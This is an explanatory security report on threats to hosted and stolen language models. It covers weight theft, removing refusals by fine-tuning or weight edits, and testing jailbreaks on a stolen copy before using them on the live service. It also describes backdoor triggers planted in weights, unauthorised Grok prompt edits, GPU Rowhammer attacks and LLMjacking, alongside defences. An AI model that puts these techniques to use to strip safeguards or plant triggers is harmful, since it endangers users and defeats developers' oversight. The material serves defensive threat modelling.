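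A separate classifier holds against an intruder who can rewrite the model but is absent from a thief's copy, even though rewriting a model sounds like the greater power. The rewritten model still runs inside the developer's service, so its answers pass through the classifier on their way to customers. The thief runs the copy on another machine and has no reason to install a classifier there. (The "Holds" assumes that the classifier receives traffic directly and does not wait for a probe to escalate it.)

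An intruder with runtime access to the model's memory can feed text straight into the process and read the answer there, without logging in or passing any filter. The gateway records none of this. But if the intruder changes the answers that customers get, those answers still have to pass the output classifier, and the gateway still logs them.

The permission check holds even in the weight-read column. A stolen copy of the weights isn't subject to the check, but it also has no connection to the document store that the check protects.

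### Locks built into the network

Some researchers have tried to build a control into the model that would refuse to work for unauthorised users. Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, describes a lock of this kind. The owner keeps a secret table of numbers, B. For each request, the software picks random coefficients α, computes a key k = αᵀB, and uses it to change the activations h at certain layers:

h′ = h ⊙ (1 + γ tanh(k)).

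The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and γ sets how strongly the key affects the network. In the most successful version, training rewards the network for answering correctly when the key comes from B and for choosing an extra "reject" answer when it does not.

Yan tested this on a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories. With a correct key it got 90.3% right, and with a wrong key or none it got 0%. Without training on wrong keys, the network learned to ignore the key and still got 88.5% right with a wrong one. A related lock on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, made the model's predictions of ordinary text useless without a correct key.

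These results concern someone who can use the network but cannot alter it, and an ordinary login already keeps out most such people. Someone who holds the weights is harder to stop. Yan makes no claim of cryptographic security and says that the lock depends on keeping B secret. The lock fails against an attacker who has the leaked weights and a small amount of labelled data, because they can retrain the network to work without a key. An intruder with runtime access might not even need to retrain it, because the running process must hold the key in memory to apply it.

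Another of Yan's versions keeps the ten picture categories and adds a separate output that estimates whether the key is false. With a wrong key, this output gave about a 98% probability that the network should reject the request, but the network still sorted 86.2% of the pictures correctly, compared with 88.2% with a correct key. The owner's software can refuse to return an answer when the extra output is high, but a thief running the same network can ignore that output.

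## What a thief gains from a copy of the weights

A thief who copies the hypothetical developer's 1 TB file and loads it onto rented machines can run the model without the developer's classifiers, logins and rate limits. The developer can't ban the thief from using the copy or log what it writes.

A developer can use those logs to detect misuse in time to act on it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees.

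A developer can also withdraw a hosted model, or retrain it after someone publishes a new jailbreak, but can't do either to a stolen copy. The same is true of open-weight models once they are downloaded, so tests on them are the best public evidence of what a thief could do. But a developer can test a model before deciding to publish it, whereas a thief may take one that the developer kept private because of what it can do.

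### How reliably people have removed refusals

The thief's copy keeps its trained-in refusals at first, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples, or by editing the weights directly.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far each answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. For each pairing of model and method, it ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one method. Not all of that harmfulness came from tampering, since one model scored 0.64 before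 it was altered.

The 10% limit matters because a model can lose its abilities along with its refusals. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, one model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. A thief would get little help from such a model, even if it answered every request.

Larger models were no safer. In a smaller set of trials using the same method, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. A 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

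Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals survive tampering. Hossain and colleagues point out that the defences that act while a customer fine-tunes a model, or repair it afterwards, need a provider who controls that training. A stolen copy has only the defences the developer built in before the theft. One of these, TAR, trains the model against simulated attacks. It lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended one. Other defences did better when the researchers restricted the attacker to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful, limits a thief has no reason to accept. Under those limits, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07.

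*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests the defences TAR and SEAM. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) cites success rates of 79% to 98% for simple weight edits against defences of this type, and 99% against an undefended model.

Direct editing also needs little hardware. Young puts the requirement at a single graphics processor. To test whether newer models resist editing better, he compared five pairs of older and newer open models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused. Depending on the pair and the method, the newer model's refusal rate was between 26 percentage points lower and 37 points higher than the older model's. Some newer models therefore resisted better, but only against a fixed amount of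 searching, and a thief could search for longer.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b before the company released it. They assumed a skilled attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and they used OpenAI's best internal training methods. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks. They then put most of their effort into making it better at biology and hacking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability, the company's threshold for a significant increase in the risk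 of severe harm.

This was reassuring about gpt-oss, because the model had limited ability even with its refusals removed. It is much less reassuring about the theft of a private model in 2026, because a thief with the weights of Mythos 5.1 would start with its skill at turning browser crashes into working attacks. Removing refusals need not add any skill. In an experiment Young cites, removing them raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

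RAND judged in 2024 that someone who stole a model's weights could abuse them almost without restraint. The later tests support this for refusals in models of up to about 120 billion parameters, roughly an eighth the size of the invented developer's model. The evidence for larger models is less systematic. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. A search for such versions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returned more than 8,000 results, though many may be variants of the same few models.

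### The machines needed to run the copy

The thief still has to pay for hardware. To run at a useful speed, the model needs processors with enough fast memory to hold all the weights, plus room for the activations. Suppose the activations need a quarter as much memory again, and each processor has 80 GB. The thief then needs

1,000 GB × 1.25 ÷ 80 GB ≈ 15.6,

or 16 processors, which would fill two servers of eight. At an assumed rent of $3 per processor per hour, that comes to $48 an hour, or about $420,000 for a year of continuous use. Five processors with 288 GB each would also be enough. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one would halve the memory, at some cost in quality.

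A patient thief could manage with far less. To produce each token, the program has to read every weight that the model uses for it. If a single server with ordinary memory can read 0.5 TB a second, and the model uses all its weights every time, each token takes two seconds. That gives about 43,000 tokens a day, enough for a few dozen long answers. (Many large models use only some of their weights for each token and would run faster.)

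So the need for hardware would prevent a thief from cheaply copying the developer's business, which requires many such sets of processors to serve its customers, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could still use the model. Some criminals could avoid renting processors by using hijacked machines, as the intruders in the Ray attacks did.

### Searching in private for inputs that work on the service

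A thief who can run the copy without refusals has little need to jailbreak the original to get answers. The original is still worth attacking because customers have connected it to their documents and tools. Suppose a bank uses the developer's hosted model to read loan applications. The thief could test thousands of hidden instructions on the copy and put only the most successful one into an application.

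The copy and the hosted model compute the same function f(x, W) as long as the developer hasn't changed W, so an input that works on one should usually work on the other. But the thief controls only part of x. The rest is the bank's system prompt and retrieved documents. The service may also choose output tokens partly at random. The thief also can't test against the developer's classifiers. If these block about 93% of harmful requests, as in the earlier example, a wording that always worked on the copy would get through about 7% of the time, unless it also hid the harmful request from the classifiers.

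Outside researchers don't have exact copies of closed models, so they search for jailbreak prompts on an open model and try them on the hosted one. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines transferability as the ability of a jailbreak prompt optimised for one language model to induce harmful behaviour in others, even those with a different design or training data.

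Recent results vary widely. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack using altered images barely transferred from a 7-billion-parameter model. It succeeded on 26% of requests to GPT-5, compared with 24% for the same requests without the attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate was 20% with the attack and 30% without it. The paper attributes the poor transfer partly to the large gap in size between the models.

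Attacks that use text have done better. In *JailBound* (2026), inputs found on a 14-billion-parameter model worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 20.8% of cases, on GPT-4.1 in 29.5% and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.2%. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the highest rates, 64.0% on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both rates count only prompts that had already worked on the open model, so they leave out failures during the search. An older automated method succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time on the same two models. All of these targets are older than the best hosted models of late 2026.

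Even the lower rates could be useful to an attacker who can try more than once. If each input had an independent 20.8% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

1 − (1 − 0.208)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The true chance is probably lower, because a model that resists one such input is likely to resist similar ones.

These experiments probably understate how useful an exact copy is to a thief. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that jailbreaks work by drawing a model's focus away from the words that reveal a harmful purpose. They often fail on a different model because its focus stays on those words. The original model has the same weights as the copy, so it would make the same mistake, at least if the surrounding text were the same.

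### What the file does not contain

Customers' conversations with the hosted model don't change its weights, so a thief who copies the weights doesn't get those conversations. The exception is if the developer trained the model on some of them, in which case it may have memorised fragments. Passwords and keys for tools are stored in the customers' own software, not in the weights.

The thief also doesn't get the next version, and a copy may fall behind quickly. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report published in July (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, while developers have been increasing the computing they use to train their best models about fivefold each year. Together these amount to a fifteenfold yearly increase in effective computing.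 The first figure comes from models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, so the current rate may differ. A year-old copy would be worth much less to a competitor, but it could still do as much harm as on the day of the theft.

The RAND report is mainly about a different asset, the know-how that developers use to build models, which it calls "algorithmic insights". These include new model designs, better training methods, and techniques for running a finished model more cheaply. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. Someone who stole this technique before its publication would not have had a model to run, but they could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

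A thief needs only machines to run stolen weights, but applying a stolen method takes computing power, data and engineers. A thief without these could still sell the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single model. They also note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. For instance, a thief can probably work out the number and size of a model's layers from the file, but not which experiments failed during development.

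Insights are also harder to guard. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee can give away an important one in a short conversation. The report lists 44 ways an adversary could obtain them. The 20 specialists it consulted judged that spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. These ratings are based on their judgement rather than on counts of real thefts. The report's main advice is to divide the knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it.

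### Known thefts, and files that anyone can download

Few thefts of weights are publicly known, according to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Alper, Reuters, October 2026). The report describes letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a single theft could wipe out the American lead in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported many cases of Chinese companies training models on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which doesn't require the weights.

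The small number of known cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft, and one that does may not disclose it. In his letters, Khanna asks for information that would help show how common thefts are.

Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In the second, intruders got in through an outside cloud provider and reached the company's development machines. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) lists model weights among the data affected.

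The other stolen data had more obvious victims. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, which makes software for shared documents. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that Uber was notifying nearly 150,000 drivers about the theft of personal details such as addresses and licence numbers. An ordinary weights file would contain none of this data. If the stolen weights belonged to unmodified open models, the thieves could have downloaded them for free, though versions that customers had trained on their own data would be worth more.

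The same is true of the invented company's public model. Everything that a copy lets an intruder do was in P before she broke in, so taking the file from the company's server adds nothing to Q. She gains only a file she could have downloaded for free, so reaching the weights doesn't mean she has already won. If the account she used to copy the file can also open the document index, that permission is the serious problem, and the company can remove it without protecting the weights.

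## What an intruder gains by altering the weights, the instructions or the running model

Stealing a copy of the weights doesn't change the original service, but an intruder who alters the weights, the standing instructions or the running computation can affect everyone who uses it. How the intruder's powers before the attack (P) compare with their powers after it (Q) depends on which of these they alter.

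### Weights with a hidden trigger

The crudest use of write access is to swap a model for a worse one, which users would soon notice. A backdoor is harder to spot. The attacker adjusts the weights so that the model answers normally until its input contains a particular piece of text, the trigger. It then produces an output that the attacker chose in advance. If W′ is the altered weights and t is the trigger, the attacker wants

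f(x, W′) ≈ f(x, W) when x does not contain t, and f(x, W′) = the chosen output when it does.

Everyone's requests go through the same weights, so at the invented company one edit would affect all 5,000 employees. It would also survive a restart. But the attacker still has to get the trigger into the model's input, either by typing it or by putting it in an email or document that the assistant will read.

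Tanveer tested how easily someone could plant such a trigger. His attacker needs write access to the weight file, some computing power and a small set of sample texts, but none of the victim's data. The method finds the weights that most affect a chosen output and adjusts them in small steps. On Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion parameters, 300 steps were enough to make a trigger produce the word "PWNED", and they took five and a half minutes. The edit changed about 0.0002% of the parameters, or roughly 5,600 numbers. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested.

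Phi-2 was the most successful case. Tanveer tried 18 models, ranging from 124 million to 31 billion parameters, though he did not complete every run. In the main series, eight models produced the exact word. Larger edits worked on two more, and different triggers worked on another. He measured side effects on ordinary text in six models, and only Phi-2 stayed within his limit. Phi-4-mini also learned the trigger, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 33 to almost 10,900. Anyone using it would have noticed a problem. Eight prompts are far too few to show that even the Phi-2 edit would go unnoticed in daily use.

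Printing "PWNED" is harmless, so Tanveer also tried to make triggers produce tool calls. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B produced the exact call he wanted, but Phi-2 still had not after 10,000 steps. He did not show any of these calls taking effect through a real tool, which would depend on what the receiving system authorises.

Suppose a supplier's email to the company contains the trigger, and the altered model responds by calling the email tool to send a contract to an outside address. If the tool blocks all outside addresses, the contract isn't sent. If it checks only whether the employee may send email, it will probably approve the request, because the request arrives under her name. A permission check can therefore work as designed and still let the attack through, unless it also tests whether the task requires the message.

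Whether the backdoor adds anything to P depends on who plants it. The invented developer's release account can already upload new weights and so change every customer's answers. For an intruder using that account, a trigger adds only secrecy and time. But someone who hijacks the account of an open model's publisher starts with no access to the company that downloads the model. Once the company installs the altered file, the hijacker can influence what its assistant writes, which they could not do before.

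### Finding a trigger in billions of numbers

A defender with a trusted clean copy can compare it with the suspect file. The Phi-2 edit stood out because its most heavily altered row of weights was 226 standard deviations above the average change. But harmless retraining also changes weights, so the comparison can show that someone changed the model but may not show why. In a separate comparison, a harmlessly retrained model scored 14.1 on the same measure and a backdoored one scored 14.6.

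Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without a clean copy. It tries unusual tokens as possible triggers and looks for suspicious actions in the answers. Of five backdoored files, it labelled four as backdoored and one as suspicious. It also labelled all 17 clean files as suspicious, so a company that relied on it would have to investigate every model it downloaded. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on some of these files, so it might do worse on new ones.

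Rounding the weights, which people often do to save memory, can break a trigger by accident. Tanveer rounded the edited weights to 8-bit precision in three models where the trigger had worked, and none produced the exact output afterwards. This is mildly encouraging for a company that rounds its models' weights, but Tanveer did not test edits designed to survive rounding.

### Files that run code when a program loads them

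Someone who can replace a model file may not need to alter the weights if the file format, like pickle, can carry code. The code runs with all the permissions of the account that loads the model, so if that account can read the company's document index, the code can too. This is an ordinary machine compromise delivered in a model file, and the model may still work perfectly.

Malicious code hidden in a model file and a backdoor in the model's weights call for different defences. A sandbox limits what malicious code can reach, but a backdoored model's output leaves the sandbox as a normal answer. A file format that stores only numbers keeps out code but not altered weights. Testing the model's answers might never reveal the malicious code.

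### Two unapproved changes to Grok's instructions

An intruder can change a system prompt without training the model or using special hardware. The new text can affect every user as soon as the service starts using it. The intruder can also write a trigger in plain language, such as "if the user mentions this supplier, recommend it". But anyone who reads the prompt can see the instruction, and restoring the old text removes it.

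In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said twice that someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without approval. xAI let users see the prompt, and in February they found an instruction in it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation (Fortune, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation, believing it would help, and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out.

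The second change came on 14 May, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes users who asked about a baseball player's salary or a streaming service's many names and got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. In its statement, also quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had violated its internal policies. It promised to

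- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on each change;
- add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review;
- set up a round-the-clock team to respond to incidents that its automated systems missed.

The February employee seems to have already had the technical ability to change the live prompt and to have lacked only permission. If so, P and Q were the same, and the weakness was that one person at xAI could make the change alone. According to xAI, whoever changed the prompt in May got around a review process. That was privilege escalation if software enforced the review, but if the review was only a company rule, the person had configuration access all along. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI did not explain how the person had such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first.

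It can also be hard to tell which answers a change has affected. Grok gave answers questioning the Holocaust death toll around the same time, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the May change had caused them.

Grok's next public failure came in July, when it posted Nazi references. xAI blamed an update to its own code "upstream" of the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Reviewing prompts would not have been enough to prevent this, because such code can add, remove or reorder instructions even when the published prompt stays the same. Publishing prompts also helps less if the public copy can differ from the live one. The programmer Simon Willison considered xAI's manual process inadequate and urged the company to update its public copy automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

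### Changing the model while it runs

To change activations, an intruder usually needs to control the process that computes them. On a typical Linux server, this requires root access (the administrator account), access to the account that runs the model with permission to inspect its memory, or the ability to change the serving program's code. An administrator of the physical machine may also be able to access a virtual machine running on it.

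An intruder who can read and write the memory of the process running the model doesn't need to understand activations to steal users' text, the machine's share of the weights, and any passwords or keys for other services held there. The intruder can also replace an answer after the model has written it.

*Activation Surgery* (Jenny, Dentan and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with full access to the weights, the runtime and the model's intermediate state. Its attack obtained harmful answers from an open-weight model on 30% of 520 test prompts. Chen's objection applies well here, because someone with that much control of an open model could also remove its refusals by editing the weights. As a way into somebody else's system, changing activations adds almost nothing to P.

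The ability to change activations could add more if the access were narrower. For example, a developer might let outside researchers adjust activations through a special interface, but not copy the weights or see customers' requests. A researcher who used the interface to get answers that the model normally refuses would gain a real capability. The developer's threat model should therefore list this interface separately from root access, even though both allow changes to activations.

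A temporary edit also helps an intruder avoid notice. The stored weights never change, so investigators who later compare the file with a clean copy will find no difference.

### Memory faults on a shared graphics processor

Many intruders don't start as administrators. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and cloud providers sometimes let several customers take turns on the same one. Each customer is allowed to run programs there but not to read or change the others' memory. An attack that breaks this separation adds to P.

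Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. An attacker who reads one row repeatedly and quickly can drain charge from the rows beside it until some of their bits change. This attack, called Rowhammer, doesn't require permission to write to the damaged rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) presents the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. The attack reduced a model's accuracy by up to 80% but did not let the researchers read the model.

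*GPUBreach* (2026) went much further by attacking page tables, the records that determine which memory a program may use. Changing a bit in the right entry can direct an attacker's program to memory that belongs to someone else. This let the researchers read and write any of the GPU's memory. According to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*, they then used newly discovered bugs in NVIDIA's driver to become root on the host computer. This worked even when the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, was turned on.

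In a passage quoted by Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*, the researchers explain that they also leaked a language model's weights. In another demonstration, they cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0% by altering one branch in the code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations. In the formula y = f(x, W), they changed f but not the input x or the weights W, so a defender who checked only the weights would have found nothing wrong.

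NVIDIA's main advice against these attacks was to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits alongside the data. The GPU can then repair one wrong bit in a small block and detect two, but it may miss three. Error correction worked against the early attacks because they changed so few bits that two rarely fell in the same block.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to hammer the target rows much harder. On an A6000, a workstation GPU, they changed about 114,000 bits per gigabyte with error correction off, compared with 16 in the *GPUHammer* experiments. With error correction on, they found 94 errors that the GPU could detect but not repair, and one that it missed. The missed error and 26 of the 94 detected errors were suitable for an attack.

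Detecting an error did not always stop the attack, because the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to shut down the affected program and an attacker could use the corrupted entry before then. Finding suitable errors took about four days, but gaining control of memory afterwards took under two minutes. The researchers then became root on the host. The error that the GPU missed let them do this even with the IOMMU on. The detected errors worked only with it off, a setting they describe as common on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux.

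An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service has an easier job. On the A6000, an unrepairable error occurred about once an hour, and each one makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it. Recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes, so an attacker who started again after each recovery would keep the GPU out of use for up to 20 minutes in every 80, or a quarter of the time.

Lin and colleagues gained root with error correction enabled, but their attacker had an ordinary account on the machine and use of the whole GPU. They did not demonstrate this version of the attack between customers sharing a GPU. They also found no changed bits on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM memory. Large data-centre GPUs generally use HBM, so the developer's 1 TB model would probably run on hardware where this attack has not worked. The company's 70-billion-parameter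 model could fit on four A6000 cards, where it would be more exposed, but only if someone untrusted could run programs on them.

NVIDIA and Google responded modestly to *GPUBreach*. NVIDIA said it might update its security advice, and Google paid a $600 reward, according to heise online's *GPUBreach*. The outlet notes that Google sometimes pays $43,000 for a serious flaw in its Chrome browser. Lin and colleagues reported their stronger attack to NVIDIA in April 2026 and, at the company's request, kept it private until 25 August, when NVIDIA planned to publish a notice.

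### Flaws in the software that serves the model

An outsider can also get in through the serving software, which accepts requests from strangers, converts them into a form the model can use, and often loads files or passes work between machines. A mistake in any of this code could let someone with only inference access run a program inside the serving process. P would then contain inference access, one of the weakest powers in the system, and Q would contain the ability to run code in the serving process, which is one of the strongest.

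The table sets the GPU attacks beside the earlier cases of Ray and PyTorch, which people use to run models or load them.

| Case | Where the attacker starts | What the attacker gains | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | Can run programs on the GPU | Can damage a model's weights in memory | Turn on error correction |
| *GPUBreach* | Can run programs on the GPU | Can read and write all GPU memory and become root on the host | Turn on error correction; repair the driver bugs |
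| Lin and colleagues | Has an ordinary account and the whole GPU, with error correction on | Becomes root on the host | Stronger error correction or memory with better Rowhammer defences |
| Ray's job interface | Can reach an exposed dashboard | Can run programs across the cluster | Close outside access and require a login |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | Can supply a file that someone loads | Can corrupt memory and possibly run code | Fix the loader and isolate it |

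Several of these attackers could end up with the same power as an administrator who edits activations, but they started without it. A defender can fix the flaw that gave them this power, even if nothing would protect the model from someone with root access.

A defender can also make the serving process less valuable to an intruder by running the company's document search and email tool on another machine under separate accounts. An intruder in the model's process can then still read the passages retrieved for employees' questions, but cannot search the whole index. Storing the index's password in the model's process would remove this protection.

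### Signing, measured loading and change review

Publishers can protect a model file with a digital signature. They compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and sign it with a secret key. The company checks the signature before loading the file. This check would catch Tanveer's 5,600 altered numbers if someone had changed them after the publisher signed the file. An unsigned hash from the same website as the file is much weaker protection, because an intruder who replaced the file could replace the hash too.

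At startup, a server that uses measured loading hashes each component, including the operating system, the serving program and the weights, and records the hashes in hardware that ordinary software cannot rewrite. Another machine compares the hashes with an approved list before sending the server any traffic or secrets. Change review usually requires a second person to approve an edit before it goes live.

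| What the intruder changes | Signing | Measured loading | Change review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Misses changes made before signing | Misses a backdoor in an approved file | Can block an unapproved release, but nobody can read a backdoor in the numbers |
| Instructions | Works only if the service refuses unsigned prompts | Misses prompts that the service fetches after startup | Can catch a bad instruction, but may miss its effects or a change in other code |
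| Running model | Misses changes in memory | Misses changes made after startup | Misses changes made outside the release process |

The controls work better together. In xAI's case, a review system could have signed each approved prompt, and Grok's servers could have refused any prompt without a valid signature. The person who made the May change would then have needed the signing key or control of the servers, as well as a way around the review. Signature checks would not have stopped a reviewer from approving a bad prompt. They would have helped in July only if they had also covered the code that assembled the instructions.

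A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is safe. If a malicious maintainer plants a trigger before the release, the file will still carry the maintainer's valid signature. Tanveer therefore treats where a file came from and how it behaves as separate questions. A company can test behaviour by sending the live service a fixed set of questions every few minutes and comparing the answers with earlier ones. This test might have caught Grok's May change before users did, since the strange replies came in response to ordinary questions. It would also catch a large fall in accuracy from damaged memory, but it would almost certainly miss a trigger that never appeared in the test questions.

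Checking the weights again while they are in memory would catch some changes that signing and measured loading miss. If the company could read its 140 GB of weights back at 20 GB a second, each check would take seven seconds. The check could reveal bits that another user had changed, but it would miss an altered calculation library unless it covered the library too. An intruder with root could make the check report success.

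Administrators can also watch the GPU's error counts, since Rowhammer often causes a burst of corrected errors before it produces one the attacker can use. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. The GPU's record of damaged rows includes only errors that the GPU detects but cannot repair, so it would not have included the single undetected error that gave the researchers their easiest way to gain root access.

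## What an intruder gains by running the model on someone else's account

An intruder who steals an API key gains inference access, the weakest of the five kinds. Anyone with a credit card can buy the same access to most hosted models, so a stolen key might seem to add nothing to P.

But every request to a hosted model is made under some account, which determines whose name is logged, who pays, which safeguards apply and which models are available. A stolen key gives an intruder whatever the victim's account had, instead of the bill, public safeguards and public models they would get by signing up honestly. Q \ P is the difference between the two accounts.

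### Stolen keys and the bills that follow

Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking. According to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, the security company Sysdig coined the word in May 2024. On 2 November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response business, Mandiant, published a report on cases Mandiant had handled that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before the intruders lost access.

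In one case an attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* attributes a bill of nearly $1 million to these calls, or about $2 each. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports the calls and the bill as separate facts. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, $2 would buy 80,000 tokens, so either the requests were very long or the bill covers more than those eight hours.

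Most of the intruders got in with stolen cloud credentials. One group collected API keys that programmers had left in public code on GitHub and tested each with a request too small to set off an alert. Another, which Google tracks as UNC6993, used a misconfigured service account key, a credential meant for a program rather than a person. It also ran a fake sign-up page where visitors pasted in data containing an active access token, which let the group bypass the visitors' passwords and second login step. A third attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that routes requests to AI models, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials.

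A publicly exposed key can also come to give access to more services over time. In February, The Hacker News (2026) warned that publicly exposed Google Cloud keys could give access to Gemini, Google's language model, if the project's owner had enabled Gemini. It was not known whether anyone had exploited this. One Reddit user claimed that a stolen key had led to $82,314 in charges in two days, compared with the usual $180 a month, but nobody seems to have verified the claim.

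In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim wasn't using AI services until the intruders enabled them, so even a company with no AI project can be billed for AI use. A key that can only send requests isn't enough to enable a service. These intruders started with broader cloud permissions and used them to give themselves inference access, so a threat model should list the power to enable a service separately from the power to run a model.

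The intruders then tried to keep and widen their access. UNC6993 tried to create more keys, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Another attacker got around rate limits by continually creating and deleting service accounts, while watching the victim's billing page to see the cost. Others searched code and databases for more passwords, or left themselves hidden accounts, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills.

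### The market for other people's access

According to Google, some criminals break into companies while others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen keys, meter their use and sell access to subscribers. One mixer, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250. Google concluded from these prices that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys.

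LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of *Financial Times* reporting, describes discounts of up to 97%, which would cut a $200 subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, told journalists that business accounts sell for much more than private ones. Average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026.

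Replacement accounts weaken bans, one of the controls that seemed to work against an intruder with only inference access. A buyer whose supplier has plenty of stolen accounts loses only a few minutes when one is banned. The logs still record every request, but under the victim's name, so the developer may investigate or ban the victim while the buyer continues on another account.

### What limits the damage from a stolen key

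At $100,000 a day, an intruder spends about $4,200 an hour. A key that expires after one hour would limit the loss to roughly that amount, provided the intruder can't obtain another. Short-lived keys would have worked well against the group searching GitHub, since most published keys would have expired before anyone found them. But they would have done little against an intruder who controlled the service account that issues new keys.

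A spending cap limits the loss however long the theft lasts, but when an intruder reaches the cap, the company's own application stops working too. The cap also fails if the intruder can use the stolen account to raise it. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes an earlier Google case involving a different limit, in which an intruder used the victim's cloud account to request a larger allowance of graphics processors, then ran several large machines at the victim's expense.

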